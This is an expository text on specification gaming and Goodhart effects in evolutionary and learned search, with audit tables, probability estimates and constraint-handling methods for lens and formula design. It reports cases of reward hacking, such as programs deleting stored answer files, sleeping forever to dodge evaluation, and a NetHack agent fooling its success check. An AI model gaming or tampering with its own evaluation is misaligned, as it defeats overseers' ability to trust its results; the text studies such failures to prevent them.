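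A program can also avoid evaluation by never finishing. In a third project, the fitness function limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Lehman and colleagues say only that changes to the fitness function, or bans on particular behaviours, eventually dealt with all the GenProg exploits.

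### The audit as a table

Each row starts with a candidate or condition to try before the run. The case beside it shows what can happen otherwise.

| Try this first | Score | Exploit | Missing constraint | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dimension at its extreme | Blur spot of a lens | System 23 metres long | Maximum length | Add the limit |
| Every part at the same point | Energy of carbon atoms | All atoms in one place | Atoms cannot coincide | Patch the model (a second violation followed) |
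| A body with its muscles off | Average ground speed | Tall body that falls over | Movement under its own power | Let the body settle before measuring |
| A tall body that stands still | Height of the centre of gravity | Tower | The body must leave the ground | Measure the lowest block (this failed too) |
| A tall body that topples | Height of the block that started lowest | Somersaulting pole | The rise must come from a jump | None reported; limit the height and require both a rise and a gap |
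| An empty list | Order of the output | Empty list every time | Output contains the input's numbers | Check contents as well as order |
| Correct answers removed | Difference from stored answers | Deleted files | Candidates cannot alter the answers | Protect the files; treat missing files as failure |
| A program that never finishes | Tests passed within a processor limit | Endless sleep | Results within a reasonable time | Limit elapsed time |

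It helps to score at least one ordinary, acceptable solution alongside the bad ones, because a bad candidate's score means little without a comparison. A fitness function that ranks a motionless tower above a modest jumper has failed, regardless of their exact scores.

Designers need to repeat the audit after every change to the score, since the carbon patch and Krcah's second measure each closed one gap and left another. A score can also have flaws even after a history of clean runs. Dharna and colleagues describe a task in the dungeon game NetHack in which an agent has to travel several levels down to find a character called the Oracle. One agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It ate a poisonous mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen look like a randomly chosen character. Eventually a monster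 next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier learning methods had run on the same task without exposing the flaw. Few designers would have thought of the mould, so the audit is best seen as a way to remove the easy exploits before the search finds them.

### What the collections of cases can prove

The case for doing an audit rests largely on anecdotes, and the way they were collected limits what they can prove. Lehman and colleagues requested anecdotes through mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, sorted into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging (candidates exploiting faults in simulators or hardware), results that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, and similarities to biology. Only the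 first two categories consist mainly of exploits, so not all 32 anecdotes describe failures.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published an essay in April 2020 to accompany their running list of specification gaming examples, which then had around 60 entries. They built the list from earlier lists and contributions by other researchers. Dharna and colleagues published a collection of 26 cases from across machine learning in August 2026. Sixteen were newly documented, and the other ten came from interviews, papers and blog posts.

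Adding up the three totals would count some cases more than once. Both the DeepMind essay and the 2026 collection include a boat-racing program that circled to hit the same targets and a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The collections also share authors. Krakovna co-wrote the 2026 paper, as did Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who led the 2018 one.

None of the collections records how many searches its failures came from, so ten exploits could have come from 100 runs or 100,000. Published research cannot supply that number either because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, papers conventionally report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. They conclude that surprises in digital evolution are common. Ninety replies to one request suggest that many researchers have such a story, but they do not give a rate per run. The paper proposes surveying researchers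 to measure how often surprises occur, and notes that the results would still depend on what people chose to report.

The stories are also a biased sample of the failures. The 2018 request went to people who already worked on evolutionary methods, and the 2026 request asked for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". The 2026 request also went directly to researchers who had shared good stories before, sometimes over drinks. People remember and retell exploits that are funny and obvious. The 2018 collection includes the 23-metre lens but not the same team's imaging lens, which met its specification on paper but would have performed disappointingly if built. Exploits like the imaging lens are more dangerous because they don't look absurd and may get built. The collections probably under-represent them, and exploits that nobody noticed are missing altogether.

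Details can also change between accounts. The inflated factor of two for the lens appears in a collection that describes itself as fact-checked and lists all four members of the lens team among its authors. For the carbon story, the collection cites no publication, so a reader cannot check it in the same way. These problems are a reason to look up the original report before relying on a number, but they do not cast much doubt on the basic events, which the people involved reported themselves.

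The collectors had good reasons to compile these stories anyway. Lehman and colleagues explain that the stories circulated by word of mouth, where they could be distorted or lost, while researchers treated the failures as nuisances, fixed them and left them out of their papers. Newcomers therefore had no way to learn from them. Lehman and colleagues also wanted to persuade biologists that evolution in a computer can be creative, which partly explains why half of their categories are not about failures. Dharna and colleagues put more weight on AI safety, arguing that scientists and regulators find it hard to cite unverified anecdotes in official documents. Krakovna and colleagues use their list to show how many ways there are to game an objective.

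One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, even without a count of all the runs, and seeing the same failure under different methods helps locate its cause. Dharna and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning later produced body shapes closely related to Sims's falling creatures in a two-dimensional simulation, so that exploit does not depend on evolutionary search. However, the task may not be the only cause that two methods share. An evolved six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without putting its feet on the ground, and a simulated humanoid trained with reinforcement learning later slid along on its hips with almost no foot contact. The task let a robot travel without walking in both cases, but both methods were also designed to collect many different kinds of behaviour, which may have contributed to the result.

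Anyone who needs to know how often their own searches produce exploits has to measure it, by inspecting the winner of every run and recording the sound ones as well as the exploits. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 20 independent runs of the same kind produce no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

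## Estimating how far selection will pull the score from the goal

An exploit rate measured on short runs does not carry over to long ones. Every extra evaluation is another chance to find a candidate whose score is badly wrong, and every generation can move the population further from the designs whose scores someone has checked. Fairly simple mathematics describes both effects. It cannot predict the exploit rate of a particular search, but it shows which errors get worse with more searching and roughly how fast.

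### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and describes four types of this effect.

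Regressional effects come from noise. A candidate with a very high score is probably good, but it was probably lucky too, so its value is lower than its score suggests. Extremal effects appear when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds higher than it was built for. Causal effects come from intervening in the system. A company that chooses a valley for its wind and covers it with windmills may slow that wind. Adversarial effects require a second agent with its own goals, such as the people who supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones.

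Regressional and extremal effects need only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as one form of it. Causal effects are rarer in evolutionary search, but they occur when a candidate can act on its own evaluator. The GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers changed its score but not the quality of its repair. Adversarial effects don't apply to a lens or a map of rock velocities, because neither has goals, but they are harder to rule out when language models write the candidates.

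Physically absurd winners are mainly extremal failures. Extra stiffness makes a shelf more useful for the first few centimetres of thickness and useless after that, but the score kept rising at the same rate, so selection produced a shelf 20 metres thick. Noise can make an ordinary shelf look better than it is, but it cannot produce one that thick. The types overlap. Krcah's motionless towers are extreme bodies, but one could also call them a causal failure, because jumping raises a creature's centre of gravity and so does being tall.

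### Noise alone

In the simplest regressional model, each candidate's score is its true value plus an error:

score = value + error

Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The two are then interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. If value has variance a and error has variance b, value accounts on average for a/(a + b) of the score.

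The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. The most valuable candidate in the pool is worth about 3.9, but the score does not identify it.

The winner's true value is lower than its score, but it is still a good candidate. Given a score of 5.4, the true value has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the chance that the winner is worse than average is below 1 in 10,000. More searching also helps, since the highest-scoring of a million candidates has a true value of about 3.4.

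Manheim and Garrabrant call this the one effect that no inexact measure can avoid. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Here the correction is to halve every score. Halving doesn't change the ranking, but correcting can if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 3 indicates a true value of 1.0 on average, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 indicates 1.5. A search that gives some candidates fewer simulation runs than others will therefore pick too many of the poorly tested ones unless it corrects for the difference in noise.

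The noise also makes the score a weak guide among finalists. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that when the distributions are normal, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero as the score cutoff rises. In the example above, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates, but only about 0.23 among those that score above 5. It makes sense to send a dozen finalists to a slower test instead of only the winner, since their order is weak evidence of which is best.

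### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when one accepts only candidates above a threshold score and keeps raising the threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of the whole population. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

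The table compares the normal error above with a heavy-tailed error (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance). It shows the median top score and the average value of a candidate with that score.

| Candidates | Top score, normal error | Value | Top score, heavy-tailed error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
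| 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 67 | 0.06 |

The two kinds of error give similar results up to about 100 candidates. Beyond that, each increase in the number of candidates makes the results of the heavy-tailed search worse, because a candidate that scores 15 is almost always an ordinary one whose score contains an enormous error. Testing the fitness function on 100 candidates would not have revealed this problem.

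Simulators can naturally produce heavy tails. In the Buckingham formula for carbon atoms, the calculated energy at a very small distance r is roughly −2/r⁶. In three dimensions, the chance that a randomly placed atom lands within r of another is proportional to r³. The chance of a false bonus larger than E therefore falls only as 1/√E, so a bonus a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. Any score that divides by a quantity that can approach zero may have the same problem.

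Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents this kind of failure. But a cap is a drawback when huge values can be real. In their example, an automated stock trader would stop responding to large gains and losses. A cap is also not enough by itself, since absurd velocity maps still beat the correct one on semblance, which can never exceed 1.

Real errors are seldom independent of value, and an example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much this matters. Values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with middling values, between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have perfectly accurate scores. The errors average zero at every level of value, and their distributions have no heavy tails. Yet a score of 6 or more requires either an exceptional candidate, about one in a billion, or a middling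 one with a lucky error, about one in a thousand. Raising the required score therefore selects middling candidates. A fitness function with an exploitable flaw is an extreme version of this, with accurate scores almost everywhere and enormous errors in one small region.

### One absurd candidate in a million

Suppose that one possible candidate in a million is absurd and outscores every sound design. The chance that N random draws include at least one such candidate is

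1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

The probability of finding one is about 2% for 20,000 draws, 50% for about 690,000, 63% for a million and 95% for three million.

The benefits of a longer search grow much more slowly than the risk of an absurd winner. If sound candidates have normally distributed values and perfectly accurate scores, the best of 20,000 lies about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million about 4.9. Fifty times as much computing improves the best sound candidate by less than one standard deviation and raises that risk from 2% to 63%.

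These figures are for random draws. Evolutionary search can find an exploit far sooner because it keeps partial improvements. If an exploit needs 20 yes-or-no features to be set correctly, a random draw gets them all right about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A typical random candidate has ten of them right. When each correct feature raises the score a little, a search that changes one random feature at a time, and keeps the change if the score improves, gets all 20 right after about 60 evaluations on average. When the score rises only once all 20 are right, the search has no partial improvements to keep and must find the exploit by chance.

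So the danger of an exploit depends less on how rare it is than on how easily selection can reach it. Every extra centimetre raised the shelf's score, and a slightly taller creature travelled slightly further when it fell, so selection could reach both exploits gradually. Deleting the answer files gave no partial credit, but it took only one step. A designer who finds no exploits in a large random sample learns that they are rare, but learns almost nothing about whether selection can reach one.

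*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves how little such a sample can guarantee. The tests it considers require a proxy to match the true value, within some tolerance, on nearly all states drawn from a continuous range. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still has its maximum at the worst possible state. The proof constructs one by copying the true value function and adding a thin spike at the worst state. The theorem shows that such proxies exist but not how likely they are, and the paper describes its own example as not particularly natural. A thin spike is also hard for evolutionary search to find because it adds no slope outside its narrow base, so proxy errors that create broad slopes are the more practical worry.

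### Attributes the score leaves out

Broad slopes can come from a trade-off between something the score counts and something it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who wants more of each of several attributes. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest.

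Their first theorem is that if such an optimiser settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible level. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

For the 1990 lens contest, the two attributes are sharpness and compactness, measured here as negative length. The score counted only sharpness, so the theorem predicts that compactness will fall to its minimum. But the contest set no maximum length, so compactness had no minimum, and the evolved system reached 23 metres.

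The theorem depends on three assumptions that should be checked before anyone relies on it. First, extra length must always add some sharpness. If sharpness stopped improving at two metres, selection would stop favouring extra length, and the length would merely drift. Second, the optimiser must finish, and the theorem doesn't indicate how long that takes. Third, the optimiser must be able to trade one attribute for another. In many problems the desired attributes occur together, or the representation links them, so an ignored attribute can improve along with the scored ones.

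The harm done when an ignored attribute falls to its minimum also depends on how low that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem, that value eventually drops below any given level if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. This theorem also requires, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem doesn't quite capture the problem, because real minimums may not be that low and because the added condition excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

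Neth illustrates the first point with an example in which two attributes, x and y, matter equally. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. The best possible total is about 6.6, with both at 3.3. An optimiser that counts only x ends with x at 4.25 and y at zero. If both started at 3, it has done harm by lowering the total from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it has raised the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25, despite reducing y to zero.

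Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which a designer can check. It holds if some ignored attribute starts above its minimum and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing. For each quantity missing from the score, a designer can therefore ask whether the starting design would be preferable to any design with that quantity at its worst possible level, however good the rest. For the length of a lens the answer is clearly yes, so length needs a limit. Asking the same question about sensitivity to manufacturing errors would have revealed the weakness of the same team's imaging lens.

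Adding the missing quantity to the score may not be enough. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad result if it weights them wrongly. In their example, a system that runs a restaurant is scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong weights it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of wood would not fix the shelf's score either. The amount of wood grows in proportion to thickness, while the stiffness score grows with the cube of thickness, so the stiffness score of a thick enough board outweighs any such penalty.

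### When a proxy stays safe

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The later paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi adds a benign case, such as the noise example above, in which the score stops correlating with value among top scorers but value keeps rising.

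For normal distributions, they also work out what happens when error and value are related. With c as the covariance between value and error, each extra point of score brings on average

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points of value. If the errors vary less than the values do, this is always positive, and selecting higher scores keeps helping. If the errors vary more, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, meaning that the worst candidates tend to get the most flattering errors, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of value. A designer with a slow but trustworthy test can estimate all three numbers from a few dozen candidates. The estimate applies only to candidates like those in the sample, and normal distributions have no holes in them.

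Another approach limits how far the optimiser may move. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes, for reinforcement learning, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference behaviour. It proves that penalising departures from that behaviour guarantees an improvement in the true reward, even though nobody can observe that reward. In experiments on several tasks known for reward hacking, training with this kind of penalty improved true performance on every task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so the penalty is weaker when the correlation is higher.

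The same reasoning applies when someone draws candidates from a reference population and keeps the top fraction q by score. In the worst case, errors could raise the selected candidates' average score by as much as √(1 − r²) × √(1/q − 1) standard deviations. If their average score exceeds the population's by more than this, their average value must also be higher than the population's. With normally distributed scores, this guarantee holds until one keeps only the top 1 in 25 candidates if the correlation is 0.9, or about the top 1 in 500 if it is 0.99.

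This is a worst case, and most proxies will do better. But a correlation of 0.99 would satisfy almost any engineer, and keeping the better half of a fixed pool nine times leaves only 1 candidate in 512. Evolutionary search also adds mutation, which can produce candidates that were not in the reference population, and the guarantee does not cover those. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that, in general, a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide, because a correlation in ordinary data is only limited evidence. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse.

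### Is it only a forgotten constraint?

A sceptic could say that the lens contest went wrong because of a simple mistake, that nobody set a maximum length, and that neither the mathematics nor the label "Goodhart's law" adds anything to that explanation. Some people who work on the law have similar doubts. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the post in which Garrabrant first set out the four types, argues that the regressional type does not resemble the original law, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid.

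The objection is mostly right for absurd winners. Once someone has seen the 23-metre lens, the useful description of the fault is "no maximum length", which shows how to fix it. Dharna and colleagues sort their failures in roughly this way, by whether a system gamed its training signal or broke a constraint its developers intended.

But a forgotten constraint does no harm until selection produces designs that violate it. After one generation, the faulty formula had still produced a good shelf. The missing constraint made the 20-metre board possible, and strong selection led the search to return it. A designer who has to choose a budget before the run, without knowing which constraints are missing, can only adjust the strength of selection.

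Some failures also occur without a missing constraint. A noisy search can pick an ordinary candidate because luck inflated its score. No rule would exclude that candidate, so the remedy is to test it again. A designer who blamed every failure on a missing rule would add restrictions that shut out good designs without reducing the noise.

### Evaluations, population size and early stopping

The number of evaluations matters most for exploits that a search finds by luck. To keep the chance of hitting a one-in-a-million exploit below 5%, a search has to stop at about 50,000 draws. Nobody knows the true rate, and a pilot run without exploits is weak evidence that it is low. If 20,000 draws contain no exploit, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence, and at that rate another 20,000 draws would very probably find one.

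For exploits that a search reaches gradually, the number of generations matters more. A search with 20,000 evaluations can run 200 generations of 100 candidates or 20 generations of 1,000. If the best shelf's board thickens by about a centimetre per generation, it ends up about two metres thicker in the first run and about 20 cm thicker in the second. A large population over few generations therefore stays closer to familiar designs, but it also makes less progress on legitimate improvements that need many steps.

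Early stopping works when real improvement comes before the exploit. It is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall. Detecting the fall requires a second measure, such as a slower simulation or an expert who inspects the current top-scoring solution. Neth describes a similar strategy called "chill optimization", which involves stopping as soon as things are getting worse, building a better proxy and starting again. It requires noticing only whether the true value is rising or falling, not measuring it. If the true value falls from the start, stopping limits the loss but brings no gain.

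How often the designer needs to check the population depends on how fast an exploit spreads. An exploit can take over a population of 100 in about seven generations, so a designer who checks every 50 generations may find that every candidate uses it. Saving the best candidate from each generation adds almost no overhead and lets the designer go back to the last good one.

A sudden jump in the top score is a useful sign that the solution needs inspecting. With normal errors, the best of 10,000 random candidates beats the runner-up by only a few tenths of a point. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the runner-up scores on average about a third less than the winner. Krcah's somersaulting creatures had scores nearly ten times better than before. There would have been no such jump with the shelf, because it got worse one centimetre at a time.

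One can also search widely and then not choose the top scorer. A quantilizer, which Cross and colleagues recommend for powerful AI systems, picks at random from the best few per cent of options. If it picks from the top 1% of random draws, its chance of choosing an exploit that turns up once in a million draws is 1 in 10,000, however many draws there are. But if the scores are otherwise accurate, the average candidate in the top 1% is only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best sound candidate among a million is at 4.9. The protection also disappears if the quantilizer picks from the last generation of an evolved population, where the top 1% may all descend from the same exploit.

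These limits need revising whenever the search improves. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) observes that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, and the same is true of a search with a faster simulator or a mutation operator that wastes fewer attempts. A fitness function that gave sound results for years on an old computer has only been tested at that computer's level of selection pressure, so someone who moves it to a machine a hundred times faster should audit it again before trusting the winner.

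## Building physical constraints into the search

When an audit finds a missing limit, such as a maximum length, someone has to add it to the code. The limit can go into the range of a variable, the score, the selection rule, a correction step or the encoding. The choice matters because some of these methods may rule out an absurdly long lens but still let one slightly over the limit win.

Suppose a rule says that no lens may be thicker than 0.1 m, and a search is comparing three lenses. Lower blur is better.

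| Lens | Thickness (m) | Excess over the limit (m) | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 20 | 19.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only A is legal, but a search that looks at nothing except blur will choose B.

### Bounds and penalties

The simplest method is to set bounds, the minimum and maximum values that mutation and crossover can produce. If the encoding restricts thickness to between 0 and 0.1, neither B nor C can arise. Bounds take almost no computing and have no weight to tune. When a winning design sits exactly on a bound, the bound has determined that dimension, so the designer should check that it matches a real physical limit.

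A bound covers only one variable, but many physical limits depend on several. The thickness of a lens at its rim, for example, depends on its width, its thickness at the centre and the curvature of both faces. If both faces bulge too strongly, they meet before reaching the rim. The design then has a negative edge thickness, even though each number is within its range.

A penalty can handle such cases. The evaluator calculates how far a candidate exceeds the limit, multiplies the excess by a weight and adds the result to the blur.

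| Penalty per excess metre | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.49 | 0.82 | C |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | A and C tie |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 40.3 | 1.2 | A |

A weight of 0.1 removes the 20-metre lens, but C still beats A because its penalty for being three times too thick is only 0.02. C loses only when the weight exceeds 1.0, which is the blur it saves (0.2) divided by its excess thickness (0.2 m). Absurd candidates are easy to penalise, so a designer should also test the weight on candidates that break the rule slightly and gain a lot by it.

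Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, warns that the system may ignore a penalised constraint when doing so gives a higher score. It advises raising the penalty's weight substantially and, if the behaviour persists, also stating the rule in the problem description.

Many programs square the excess before multiplying it, which makes the score smoother but treats small violations leniently. C's excess of 0.2 becomes 0.04, so it now takes a weight above 5 to beat C. More generally, suppose that near the limit each extra metre of thickness reduces the blur by s. With a squared penalty of weight w, the total is lowest at an excess of

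x = s/(2w)

Between A and C, the blur falls by 0.8 per metre of thickness, so s = 0.8. With a squared penalty of weight 10, the best-scoring lens is 4 cm too thick, and with a weight of 100 it is 4 mm too thick. No finite weight removes the excess completely, but an unsquared penalty does once its weight exceeds s. A designer who prefers a squared penalty can set the limit in the code slightly below the real one.

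Very large weights have a drawback too. The best legal design often lies right at the limit, and a search that tolerates slightly illegal candidates can approach it from both sides. It can also cross a strip of illegal designs that separates two legal regions. A huge penalty prevents both by making the score drop sharply as soon as a design crosses the limit.

An augmented Lagrangian adds an unsquared penalty, with weight λ, to the squared one and adjusts λ during the search, so no single weight has to be chosen for the whole run. The excess that scores best is now (s − λ)/(2w). In the example with w = 10, the search starts at λ = 0 and settles 4 cm over the limit. The method then raises λ by 2wx, which is 0.8. This equals s, so the excess disappears in the next round. A real lens needs more rounds because s changes with the design. *Constrained optimization of a zoom lens with CMA-ES algorithm*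 (2025), from the electronics company Thales and the French research institute Inria, designs a photographic zoom lens by combining the augmented Lagrangian with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns during the run which combinations of changes tend to help.

### Feasibility first, repair and separate objectives

The engineer Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way to do without weights in 2000. Deb's rules compare candidates in pairs:

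1. A legal candidate beats an illegal one.
2. Of two legal candidates, the one with the better score wins.
3. Of two illegal candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Lens A therefore beats B and C however sharp they are, and C beats B because its excess is 0.2 m and B's is 19.9 m. The third rule gives the search a direction even when every candidate is illegal. But quality plays no part until the search reaches legal designs, so the population may fill with whichever poor legal design it reaches first. The rules also need a single number for the total violation, so someone has to decide how a lens being 2 mm too thick compares with its focal length being 1% off. And a constraint that demands an exact value, such as a focal length of 100 mm, needs a tolerance, since almost no random candidate will hit it.

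Repair turns an illegal candidate into a legal one before it is scored. Clipping would set the thickness of B and C to 0.1 m, and the evaluator would then calculate the blur of the clipped lenses. The blur would probably be worse, because the lenses' curvatures suited their original thickness. If the search scored the original lenses and clipped only the final winner, it would still select B for its blur of 0.5, but the clipped lens it returned would never have been scored.

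*Lens Optimisation Using the LLaMEA Framework Specifically for Optical Lens Design* (Lev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, uses a language model to write programs that optimise a six-element lens. Each program picks the glass for every element by its number in a catalogue of 120. The early evaluator accepted fractional numbers, such as 41.5, and some programs achieved better scores by using these nonexistent materials, which Lev calls "phantom glasses". The evaluator now repairs each design before tracing any light, clipping every variable to its range and rounding the glass numbers, which removed the exploit.

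Rounding makes the search harder in another way. Every value between 41.5 and 42.5 now gives the same lens, so a small mutation usually has no effect, and a slightly larger one switches to a glass that may bend light quite differently.

The designer can also treat the constraint as a second objective and keep the two scores separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates. With blur and thickness as the objectives, it keeps all three lenses, because A is the thinnest, B is the sharpest, and C is thinner than B and sharper than A. This is useful if thickness is negotiable, since the designer can see how much sharpness each extra centimetre adds. It is unsuitable for a firm limit, because the 20-metre lens stays in the population and keeps producing offspring.

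Selection also weakens as objectives are added. If the results on m objectives are unrelated, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 2/2^m. That is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/8 for four and about 1/500 for ten, so with ten objectives almost every candidate survives.

### Constraints in current lens design

Lens designers now combine several of these methods. Antonov and colleagues searched for a Double-Gauss lens, a six-element layout common in cameras, with 18 continuous variables and six choices of glass. Their score is the squared blur plus five squared penalties. The penalty for light rays that the lens blocks or traps has a weight of 10. The other four each have a weight of 1 and apply to surfaces that cross each other, glass or gaps too thin to manufacture, too little space in front of the sensor, and a focal length that misses the target of 95.5 mm.

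With squared penalties, small violations can remain, but the total score limits their size. The best design scored 0.0003, so no penalty with a weight of 1 can have contributed more than that. The corresponding violation is at most √0.0003, or about 0.017. If the penalties are in millimetres, like the lens dimensions, that is about 0.017 mm.

The search also has bounds. Lev, who used the same simulator, lists a maximum of 20 mm for each of the six elements and 50 mm for each of the two adjustable air gaps. Together they can take up no more than 220 mm, so the search can't produce a piece of glass 20 metres thick. In the evolutionary search by Antonov and colleagues, the simulator calculates where the light comes to a focus and puts the sensor there. This leaves one fewer variable to search and rules out every design with the sensor in the wrong place.

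These constraints kept the designs realistic, but the search did not beat a finely tuned reference lens, which scored 0.00007 (lower is better), four times better than the best evolved design. A standard CMA-ES search with the same number of evaluations reached 0.001. Lev's best program reached 0.000118 after a million evaluations, still worse than the reference lens.

The score still omits manufacturing tolerances and total cost, which Antonov and colleagues list as future work, so their search could favour a design that is as sensitive to small errors as the evolved imaging lens of 2005. To address this, the search returns many designs, and engineers can choose among them by cost, tolerance, the availability of glass, and structural constraints that nobody knew about when the search began. An average run returned 14,741 candidates, spread over 636 combinations of glass types and curvature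 directions. This is a sensible way to handle constraints missing from the score, as long as some of the designs happen to satisfy them.

### Formulas that must have the right units

Placing the sensor by calculation is a small example of a more general method, which is to use an encoding that cannot represent solutions that violate the constraints. Schoenauer and Sebag describe a larger example from mechanics. An indentation test presses a hard point into a material and records the resisting force. The aim was to find a formula that gives this force from the material's properties, the depth of the dent and the speed at which it deepens.

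The search used genetic programming, which evolves formulas or programs stored as trees. In its basic form, crossover can swap any part of one formula for any part of another. Most of the resulting formulas make no physical sense because they add quantities with different units, such as metres and seconds.

To prevent this, Sebag and A. Ratle wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas. It represents each unit by its powers of mass, length and time, so the newton, which is kg·m/s², becomes (1, 1, −2). An expression with a given unit can be a sum or difference of two expressions with that unit, or a product of two expressions whose powers add up to that unit's powers. For example, a stiffness in newtons per metre, (1, 0, −2), times a length, (0, 1, 0), gives a force. Every candidate starts as an unspecified expression in newtons, and the rules determine how it can be filled in. Crossover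 and mutation follow the same rules.

The grammar shrinks the search space enormously. The table shows the number of possible expressions for three limits on the depth of the tree.

| Maximum depth | Without unit rules | With unit rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 820,000 | 24 | 34,000 times |
| 22 | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 10 million times |
| 34 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 billion times |

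The results were also better than those of a grammar without units, by an average of six standard deviations. Other researchers had tried penalising formulas with inconsistent units, which does not shrink the search space. Schoenauer and Sebag consider it more efficient to restrict the search to legal candidates where possible.

The difficulty came at the start of the run, when formulas built at random grew very long because few of the grammar's rules end a branch. With a depth limit, the program spent much of its time building formulas and throwing them away, and those it kept were so alike that evolution hardly recovered. Making the branch-ending rules more likely took a lot of tuning and barely helped. The solution was to calculate in advance the smallest depth at which each kind of expression could be completed, so that the program could choose at random among only the rules that left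 enough depth to complete the formula.

A restriction like this can also remove correct answers. The grammar allows only whole-number powers from −2 to 2, which gives 5³ = 125 units. Fracture toughness, a standard measure of how well a material resists cracking, involves the square root of a length, so the grammar can't express its units. The restriction also doesn't guarantee that a formula is correct, because doubling the right formula makes it wrong without changing its units.

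### Rock with a possible history

Requiring consistent units is an unusually safe constraint because every correct physical law satisfies it. Geological rules are less reliable. Singh's 2006 thesis describes several attempts to add such rules to the seismic search, after the Voronoi encoding had produced absurd velocity maps that fitted the data well.

The first attempt encoded how the rock had formed. A candidate was a stack of flat layers, a set of faults, and the distance the rock had slid along each fault. A program then simulated the sliding to produce the present-day cross-section, on the assumption that layers keep their length and thickness as they deform. Singh compares the layers to the pages of a folded paperback. Each candidate was now a structure that this kind of deformation could have produced, so the search could no longer generate a heap of unrelated blocks.

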